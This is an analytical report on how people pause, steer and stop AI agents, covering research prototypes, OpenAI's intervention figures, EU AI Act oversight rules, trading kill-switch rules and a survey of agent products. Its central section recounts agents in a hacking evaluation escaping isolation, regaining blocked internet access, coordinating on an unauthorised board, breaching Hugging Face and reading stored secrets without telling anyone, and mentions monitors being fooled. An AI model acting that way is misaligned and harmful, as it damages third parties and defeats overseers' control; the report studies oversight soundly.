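The user can also decide when to intervene. Yang and Weng (2025) demonstrated such a system, *ResearStudio*, at the EMNLP conference. One agent writes the plan as a to-do list in an ordinary file, and another carries out the first unfinished item. The user can watch both agents in a browser, pause the run, edit the list or any other file, run commands, then let the agents continue.

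If the agent starts writing a faulty program, for example, the user can pause the agent and correct the code directly instead of describing the mistake in a message. Pausing holds back all further calls to the models. This suggests that a command already running could still finish, as it can in OpenClaw's steer mode.

ResearStudio answered 74% of the questions correctly on the test set of GAIA, a set of questions that require searching and using tools. Yang and Weng ran all these tests without human intervention, so the result shows only that adding the controls did not prevent the system from working well alone. It does not support the conclusion they draw from it, that collaboration improves the system's capability.

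Users can intervene usefully only if they can follow what the agent is doing. *InterDeepResearch* (2026) therefore lets users pause and redirect the agent, see an overview of the research, and trace each conclusion to its evidence. In the bus example, the councillor could see that a cost estimate came from a much larger city and ask for a better comparison, without reading everything the agent had collected.

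*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies how people correct a plan that several agents will carry out. Its prototype, AMBIPOM, displays the plan as a diagram of tasks for agents that specialise in code, maths, search or common sense. Users can either describe a change in words, which a language model turns into a new plan, or edit the diagram themselves. According to the paper, the software applies simple edits, such as deleting a task or giving it to another agent, exactly as the user makes them, without using a model.

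People in the study combined written requests to the model with their own edits to the plan. A request such as "spend less on the history section" is quick to write, but the model may also change other parts of the plan. Deleting the history task by hand changes only that task, but the user then has to check whether a later task depended on it. For a plan with dozens of tasks, it is reasonable to request large changes in words and make the critical ones by hand.

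### Approving a plan and correcting it later

Many commercial products offer less than this. Google's Gemini Deep Research lets the user intervene before the research begins but not while it is running, according to a 2025 comparison by Yang and Weng. In May 2026, Ai and colleagues wrote that the commercial products they compared, including Google's, allowed at most one such step, at the start. Like Gemini Deep Research, Claude Code's bundled research workflow takes no user input while it runs.

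| | Approving the plan | Correcting after evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| What the user knows | What they want and their own circumstances | Also what the agent has found so far |
| Work lost through a change | Almost none | Whatever the change makes irrelevant |
| When the user has to be available | Once, at the start | Whenever something important turns up |

The councillor can add a section on how batteries perform in winter to the plan for the bus report, because they know that the town is cold. Suppose the agent then finds that the electricity network can't supply the bus depot until 2030. The councillor would now want to know about hybrid buses or a different depot, and would no longer need ten pages on chargers. They couldn't have put these changes in the plan, because they didn't know about the supply problem.

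If the product accepts no corrections, the agent finishes the report on chargers and the councillor has to start again. The councillor can reduce this waste by setting a rule in advance, such as "If you find something that rules out the main option, put it first and compare the alternatives." This works if the agent recognises such a finding and the councillor would be happy with any sensible alternatives. It doesn't let the councillor pick the ones that are politically possible.

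Plan approval is still worth having. It requires little effort, and people seem to take it seriously, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than ordinary approval prompts. But approval at the start covers only the user's goals and known limits, not how the agent later interprets a surprising result.

When a user changes direction later, the agent's earlier conclusions can make its work worse. *SteerSearch* (2026) describes search agents trained to accept new questions partway through a response. The training setup normally removes earlier reasoning and answers when the question changes. Keeping the reasoning lowered performance by 1 to 2 percentage points, depending on the model. Keeping both the reasoning and the completed answers lowered it by 2.8 points for one model and 7.5 for the other, probably because a finished answer draws the model back to the old question. Huang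 and colleagues found something similar with old dialogue in coding agents. A councillor who redirects the bus report should therefore tell the agent which conclusions no longer matter.

### How often people intervene in AI research work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, reports that over half of successful "4-8 hour tasks" in the previous six months involved one or more interventions. *Long AI jobs still need human review checkpoints*, a Collab365 Spaces post from the same month, cites figures from it as evidence that people still intervene in long AI jobs.

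The hours are OpenAI's estimate of how long the task would take a person, not how long the agent ran. An agent might finish a six-hour task in 20 minutes, or work on it all night. The figure is about difficult tasks, although Collab365 Spaces treats it as evidence about long runs.

OpenAI doesn't define "intervention", so the term could cover a new research direction, a corrected file path or a message telling the agent to continue. The company used an AI agent to judge whether tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

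OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering to succeed, especially on complex tasks. The figure fits that conclusion but can't establish it, because it covers only successful tasks. Suppose people intervened in 80 tasks, of which 60 succeeded, and left 50 alone, of which 40 succeeded. Then 60% of the successful tasks had an intervention, even though tasks with an intervention succeeded less often (75%) than tasks without one (80%). People may also intervene mainly in tasks that are already going badly, which would make intervention look less useful than it is.

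According to OpenAI's description of the work, its researchers still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. The researchers' decisions are largely the ones that autoresearch leaves open, such as whether a score is still worth improving.

The volume of agent work also limits how closely people can follow it. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A researcher running three agents can't watch them all at once, so it matters whether the researcher intervened after noticing a problem or because the agent asked, but OpenAI's figure for interventions doesn't distinguish the two.

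## The Hugging Face incident: when the operator learned what its agents were doing

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time, but it didn't learn of the break-in until about a week after the agents had lost access.

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use security weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another.

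Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. The investigators worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, some of which ran for days, so no person could have followed them all.

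### From the first misconduct to the halt

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. Times are in UTC, and "day only" means neither OpenAI's report nor the investigation gives an exact time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time |
|---|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent tries to get around the block on internet access and fails | Day only |
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | 17:06 |
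| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No exact day |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to an ExploitGym run but let the run continue | Day only |
| July 5 | After an outage caused by the agents, OpenAI opens a security incident | 19:50 |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | Day only |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access | 00:06 |
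| July 11 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face | 04:38 |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the agents | Day only |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | Day only |
| July 19 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems | 12:03 |
| July 19 | OpenAI begins stopping the runs | 17:37 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | Day only |
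| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement | Day only |

OpenAI doesn't state when a person first read the July 19 alert, when someone decided to stop the runs, or when the last run ended. It is therefore unclear how much of the 5-hour, 34-minute delay passed before anyone noticed the alert and how much was spent investigating it. The alert came just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The June 27 and July 5 alerts also came on weekends, though OpenAI doesn't cite the timing as a cause. During the July 19 delay, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, from OpenAI's own systems.

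Outsiders can't check much of this timeline. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and the company limited them to investigating the period from June 26 to July 13. The events of May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's safeguards and response were outside the investigation's scope. Nearly all the transcripts they read date from July 7 or later. They couldn't query the main model or retrieve data themselves, and they hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publishing theirs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The evidence is therefore stronger for what the agents did than for what OpenAI's staff knew.

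### Why a faster stop would have changed little

Between the agents regaining internet access on July 8 and OpenAI starting to stop the runs on July 19, 281.5 hours passed. If OpenAI had stopped every agent at the moment of the July 19 alert, it would have shortened that period by only

5.6 ÷ 281.5 ≈ 2%

Yue could see her OpenClaw agent deleting mail, but her messages didn't stop it. At OpenAI, nobody with the authority to send a stop command understood what was happening for most of the incident, so nobody sent one, and a better stop button would not have helped.

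By July 19 the attack on Hugging Face was already over. Hugging Face had cut off the agents on July 13, and many of them had exited together at about 01:30 on July 12. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended those runs, because the agents had not discussed running out of budget at the same time. If so, the largest halt of the incident may have been unrelated to the attack.

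An OpenAI team had already seen the message board and the internet access in late May, and the staff who responded on June 27 also identified the message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these early observations as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

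OpenAI doesn't explain why its on-call staff advised on June 27 that there was no need to stop the run. The activity may have looked normal because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to search for weaknesses.

Stopping that run would not necessarily have prevented the break-in two weeks later. After the July 5 alert, OpenAI took the affected service offline, blocked the routes it had found and rebuilt the service. It resumed testing on July 7, before staff understood how the agents were working together, and agents were back on the internet within a day.

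### What monitoring might have changed

OpenAI's security tools ran throughout and produced the alerts. The missing safeguard was chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks the agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI already used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), "These monitors did not run on the evaluations in this incident."

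OpenAI adds that the system it had in place by August would have paged its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". The first confirmed breach was at 04:38 on July 11, so the page would have come before 04:38 on July 10, more than nine days before the alert that led to the halt.

This is plausible, because many agents wrote openly that they were exceeding their task. A test at Anthropic, described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), also supports reading both an agent's reasoning and its actions. A METR researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled Anthropic's existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

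However, OpenAI's claim is about its August system, after it had used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. It doesn't state how well the July version would have done. It also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters in a hacking test, where even a well-behaved agent may write about attacking software. A page would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody acted on the June 27 alert.

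### Agents that noticed but did not tell anyone

The agents could have alerted a person themselves. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so, and none went ahead. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, where only other agents would normally see them.

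The true number may be higher, because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for the search. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it was also one of the two models involved in the attack. They found no sign that it had lied to them but couldn't rule this out.

A few agents refused to take part. One judged another agent's activity malicious and concluded that it should stay away, and OpenAI quotes others that reached the same conclusion. Of 533 agents that were on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. Each refusal kept only that agent out of the attack, and none alerted OpenAI. If the software had sent a refusal to a person, staff might have learned of the attack while it was still going on.

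The agents had their own sign-off points, which involved no person. They coordinated with words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a plan before going ahead. Another agent paused because it doubted that it should run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but continued when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the prompt told the agents what to do if they got stuck. This matters because 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

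OpenAI now plans to reward models in training for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An agent that asks for clarification still needs somewhere to send the question and someone to answer it.

### Stopping one agent and stopping a group

In an ordinary run, stopping an agent can also stop its subagents because the software records which agent started them. The agents in this incident were in separate runs and had found one another through the message board. Stopping one run and all its subagents would have left the others working, with access to everything the stopped agent had shared.

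Once the agent that started the main board had passed on its notes, the work could have continued even if OpenAI had stopped that agent. It passed them on about ten hours after starting the board, to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent then assigned work to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to it.

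Removing the leaders did not stop the attack either. The investigators' software identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack, and all of them had exited by early July 12. Activity fell sharply, but on July 13 the remaining agents gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI service. On July 19, agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain that access.

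As in OpenClaw, background programs may have kept running after the agents that started them had stopped. One program posted a message about three and a half hours after its agent's transcript ended, but some transcripts were incomplete, so the agent may still have been running.

To halt a group like this, an operator therefore has to stop all the agents and their programs, prevent new runs from starting, and remove the shared notes and stolen credentials. OpenAI did much of this on July 19 and 20. It stopped the active runs, blocked new ones, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but on July 29 OpenAI found another version still running and shut that down too.

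### Can a company still shut down a rogue group?

As of August 2026, OpenAI required chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors identifying a problem. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.

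OpenAI has also set a rule for these alerts in advance. If the staff paged about an alert can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On June 27, before this rule existed, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

If OpenAI meets both targets, it will pause the activity within about an hour of the monitors identifying it. That is much faster than in July, but on July 11 the agents posted live Hugging Face credentials on the message board just 26 minutes after first obtaining internal data. OpenAI is therefore developing software to end an evaluation if nobody answers a page, and tools to halt all runs of a given type across the company. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. This would avoid the wait for a person, but false alarms would then end legitimate tests.

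In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR summarised an assessment of internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

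The July incident is broadly consistent with METR's judgement, since OpenAI began stopping the runs within six hours of the alert on July 19. But it wasn't a strong test, because the agents were trying to pass an evaluation, not to survive a shutdown. METR's judgement also assumes that the company is investigating or making a determined effort to shut the agents down. OpenAI had investigated on June 27 and July 5 without recognising the scale of the problem, and it made no determined effort to shut the agents down until July 19.

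METR published the full assessment in May, before the incident. OpenAI began training the research model behind most of the attack in May or June, so the assessment probably didn't cover that model. METR warned that rogue deployments able to withstand more would become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".

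## The legal duty to provide a stop, and what thirty products document

The developers of OpenClaw, Claude Code and Inspect decided for themselves what kind of stop to build. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will require some developers to provide a stop, but its rules on human oversight don't apply yet. A survey of 30 agent products shows how many already document a way to stop them.

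### What Article 14 requires

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider must design a "high-risk" system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
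- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

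Two qualifications weaken the duty to provide a stop. The whole list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the last item offers a choice between intervening and interrupting. A provider might argue that letting users edit an agent's plan counts as intervening, so no stop is needed. That argument looks weak for an agent that can do lasting harm, because oversight must also match the system's risks and level of autonomy. Courts haven't yet had a reason to settle the point.

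Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. A workflow that takes no input while it runs could comply if someone can monitor it, halt it and reject or reverse its results. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, migration, border and asylum work.

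A typed request that the software treats as an ordinary message, like the ones Yue sent to OpenClaw, would probably not count as a "similar procedure", because it doesn't force the system to halt. But Article 14 probably wouldn't have applied to Yue's agent anyway, since sorting private email is not a high-risk use.

### Which agents count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* gives two ways a system can become high-risk. The system may be a regulated product, such as a machine, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent safety assessment. Or it may have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

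A system with a listed use can avoid being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people.

An agent that tidies a mailbox or edits code is neither a safety component nor on the list, so Article 14 may not cover most general task agents. The Digital Omnibus amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrow the definition of a safety component by excluding systems intended only for user assistance, automation or convenience.

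However, a general agent can become high-risk because of how its provider presents it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as intended if a provider markets a product as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising shows the product screening job applicants. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls this effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that it may set a high bar for providers.

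If regulators follow the draft strictly, Article 14 could cover many more agents than the list of uses suggests. A deployer can also take on the provider's duties. For example, if a company turns a general agent into a recruitment tool, and the provider had excluded that use, the company becomes responsible for providing the oversight measures.

A provider can't avoid the rules by dividing work among several agents. According to Freshfields, another law firm, the draft treats systems that work together towards one purpose, including agentic ones, as a single system for classification. If one subagent reads CVs, a second scores them and a third writes to the applicants, the three form one recruitment system, even though the third only sends email. Adding a person to approve the results doesn't automatically change the classification, although it may help a provider argue that the system only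 prepares a decision.

### The dates and the guidance so far

The rules were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses and from August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus moved those dates to December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late.

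A system on the market before a cut-off date has to comply with the rules only if its design later changes significantly, though systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline in 2030. The draft guidelines give the cut-off as August 2, 2026, but the Commission wrote them before the amendments became law. Agents change often, so few providers could rely on this exception for long.

The consultation on the draft guidelines ran until July 23, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines cover only whether a system is high-risk, and the Commission plans separate guidance on how to meet the requirements, including human oversight. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published its own guideline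 on Article 14.

A European technical standard on human oversight is also in preparation. DIN, the German standards body, published an English draft in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on August 7, 2026, and took comments until October 7. The draft's table of contents separates three kinds of oversight: reviewing results afterwards, intervening after an alert and monitoring continuously. It also lists clauses on how quickly people must react, what to do if they can't intervene in real time, and how a system moves to a safe state. Article 14 sets no time limit for a stop, so the clause on reaction time could matter a lot for agents that can do damage within minutes, like those in the Hugging Face incident.

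### A safe state for half a batch of emails

Suppose a company uses an agent to choose among 400 job applicants and email each one an invitation or a rejection. This is a recruitment system, so Article 14 would probably apply. After 200 emails have gone out, a recruiter notices a problem and presses stop.

Article 14 doesn't define a safe state. A factory robot can usually reach one by stopping in a position where it can't hurt anyone. The safe state for the emails depends on why the recruiter pressed stop.

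| Reason for the stop | What would be safe |
|---|---|
| The agent misread the applicants' qualifications | Send nothing more, then correct the emails already sent |
| The emails are right, but the link for booking interviews is broken | Hold the rest, repair the link and continue |
| The emails are right, and interview places go to whoever replies first | Close the booking page too, or the first 200 applicants get an unfair advantage |
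| An attacker has taken control of the agent | Send nothing more and cancel the agent's access to the mail account |

The software may not be able to determine why the recruiter stopped the agent. A sensible minimum is that the agent sends no more email, a record shows who received what, and nothing restarts until a person decides. The agent shouldn't send corrections by itself, because it may repeat the mistake that led the recruiter to stop it.

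Even this minimum can fail if the emails are no longer under the agent's control. The agent might write all 400 in the first minute and pass them to a mail service that sends one every three seconds, so the batch takes 20 minutes. If the recruiter presses stop after ten minutes, the agent has already finished, and the mail service still sends the remaining 200. Article 14 requires the system to halt, but a provider could argue that an outside mail service isn't part of its system.

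The company could avoid much of the problem by having the mail service hold every message for 15 minutes. A recruiter who cancelled the batch after ten minutes would then stop all 400 emails. The delay hardly matters for a job application but would matter for a fraud warning.

### What trading firms must be able to cancel

EU rules on algorithmic trading are much clearer about what a stop must cover. Trading firms use software that sends buy and sell orders to exchanges and other venues, often faster than people can follow. *Article 12 Kill functionality*, part of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel "any or all of its unexecuted orders" at every venue it is connected to. An unexecuted order is one that hasn't yet resulted in a trade.

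ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's markets regulator, explains that a firm with several trading systems can use a mixture of switches and procedures instead of connecting them all to one button. A single decision must still be able to withdraw all the firm's orders, or any subset of them, at once.

| | Trading rule | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| What the stop must reach | Unexecuted orders at all connected venues, including clients' orders | "The system" |
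| How fast | Immediately | No time given |
| Stopping only part | Required | Not mentioned |
| Tracing who is responsible | The firm must link each order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client | Not part of this article |
| Result | The orders are gone, but completed trades remain | A safe state, with no definition |

In the recruitment example, the 200 waiting emails are like unexecuted orders, and the 200 already sent are like completed trades. A similar rule for agents could require that one decision cancel all of a run's pending actions, including those by subagents, background programs and outside services. The operator would also need to know which agent had requested each action. That would help with a group of agents in separate runs, like the one in the Hugging Face incident.

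Under the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, a trading venue must also be able to cancel a member's orders, for instance when a technical problem prevents the member from doing so. Agents seldom have a formal backup of this kind, but the services they use can sometimes act as one, as Hugging Face did when it cut off OpenAI's agents.

The comparison has limits. Orders are standardised, and a venue knows which ones are still waiting. An agent might send an email, edit a file and book a flight in one run, and no common command cancels all three. A rule for agents might therefore have to exclude actions that nobody can cancel, or require approval before an agent takes them.

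Cancelling can also do harm. Suppose a trading program buys 1,000 shares and is about to place a second order that would protect the firm if their price falls. If the firm cancels that order, it holds the shares unprotected. ESMA mentions "adequate and gradual procedures" to avoid disrupting the market. Agents need similar procedures for paired actions, such as copying a company's records to a new database and then deleting the old ones.

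### What the AI Agent Index found

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, recorded what developers had published about 30 widely used agents up to December 31, 2025. They covered 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 products for automating business tasks, with 45 fields of information for each. They read public documents, explored demos where possible and asked the companies for corrections. They did not test how the agents behaved, so the results cannot show whether the stops that companies describe work.

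| Control | What the Index found |
|---|---|
| Stopping | 20 products document a way to pause or stop; 4 that run autonomously do not |
| Approval | 3 command-line agents ask before sensitive operations, such as editing files; 4 browser agents ask only before high-risk steps, such as payments |
| Watching live | 5 products have a mode for watching critical actions |
| Activity logs | 10 products show detailed actions and reasoning; 6 show summarised reasoning without the detailed actions |
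| Usage statistics | 12 products show none, or only tell users when they reach a limit |

The four products without a documented stop are Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. The remaining six products are in neither group.

Some business products have a stop that is too broad, because the customer can only halt all its agents at once or withdraw the agent from use. An administrator who sees a recruitment agent making mistakes might hesitate to halt it, because that would also halt the agents that answer customers. The trading rule avoids this problem by requiring firms to be able to cancel any subset of their orders.

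Gaps in the activity logs may be as serious as missing stops. For many business products, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public documents whether a customer can monitor an individual run. Without monitoring, the recruiter might learn about the wrong emails only when applicants complained. Eleven of the 30 products are advertised as automating business functions such as human resources, sales and support. Some of these could count as high-risk under the draft guidelines, and their providers would then have to enable monitoring as well as a stop.

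### The five levels of autonomy

The Index uses a scale from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, to describe how much an agent does on its own. Each level is named after the user's role. The examples apply the scale to clearing out a mailbox.

| Level | User's role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user chooses the messages, and the agent deletes them |
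| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent plan together and divide the folders between them |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads the work and asks the user what matters to them |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone but asks before it deletes anything |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone while the user watches |

Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, so one product can cover several levels. Staufer and colleagues put Claude Code at levels 1 to 4, depending on its settings. They put chat products generally at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. Business products are at levels 1 to 2 while the customer is designing an agent, but often at 3 to 5 once the agent is in use. At that point, a new email or a change in a database can start it without anyone present.

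The scale doesn't measure how easily someone can stop the agent. A level 5 agent with a fast, complete stop may be safer than a level 4 agent that asks for approval but can't be interrupted afterwards. Buyers should therefore check both an agent's level and how easily it can be stopped.

Staufer and colleagues conclude that browser agents offer limited opportunities to intervene during a run, citing Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, where users can't easily steer the agent until it finishes. This is weak evidence about browser agents in general, since the paper counts five of them, and two others, ChatGPT Atlas and Opera Neon, let users watch critical actions live. The AI Agent Index website also classifies Browser Use as a business product. Users may still be able to end a Browser Use or Comet run that they can't easily redirect, since neither is among the four products without a documented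 stop.

### Undocumented stops and changed products

A product may have a stop that its public documents don't mention. Staufer and colleagues use "None found" when they found no information and "None" only when they confirmed that a feature was absent. They read documents only in English and Mandarin. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

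MobileAgent and n8n both have open-source software that people can run on their own computers. A user who does so can normally end the program through the operating system, as Yue did on her Mac mini, even if the documentation doesn't describe a stop. Ending the program might still leave emails waiting at an outside service.

Some entries may also be out of date. Rework, a software vendor, reports that a March release of HubSpot, apparently in 2026, added approval controls for the tools that agents use on customer records. Those controls would improve approvals but wouldn't help customers stop an agent. Adversa AI, a security company, states in its undated assessment *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks* that customers can't stop an individual running agent. It adds that HubSpot's Prospecting Agent sends sales emails by itself once an administrator has set it up. If this is still true, a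 customer who notices a mistake halfway through a batch has no direct way to stop only that agent. A test of the current product would be more reliable than either source.

A documented stop can also be incomplete. The Index's entry for Claude Code states that users can pause or stop the agent at any time, but subagents' processes can keep running after a workflow stops. Before buying any product, a company could check for this by having the agent send 100 test emails to the company's own address, pressing stop after about 50 and counting how many more arrive.
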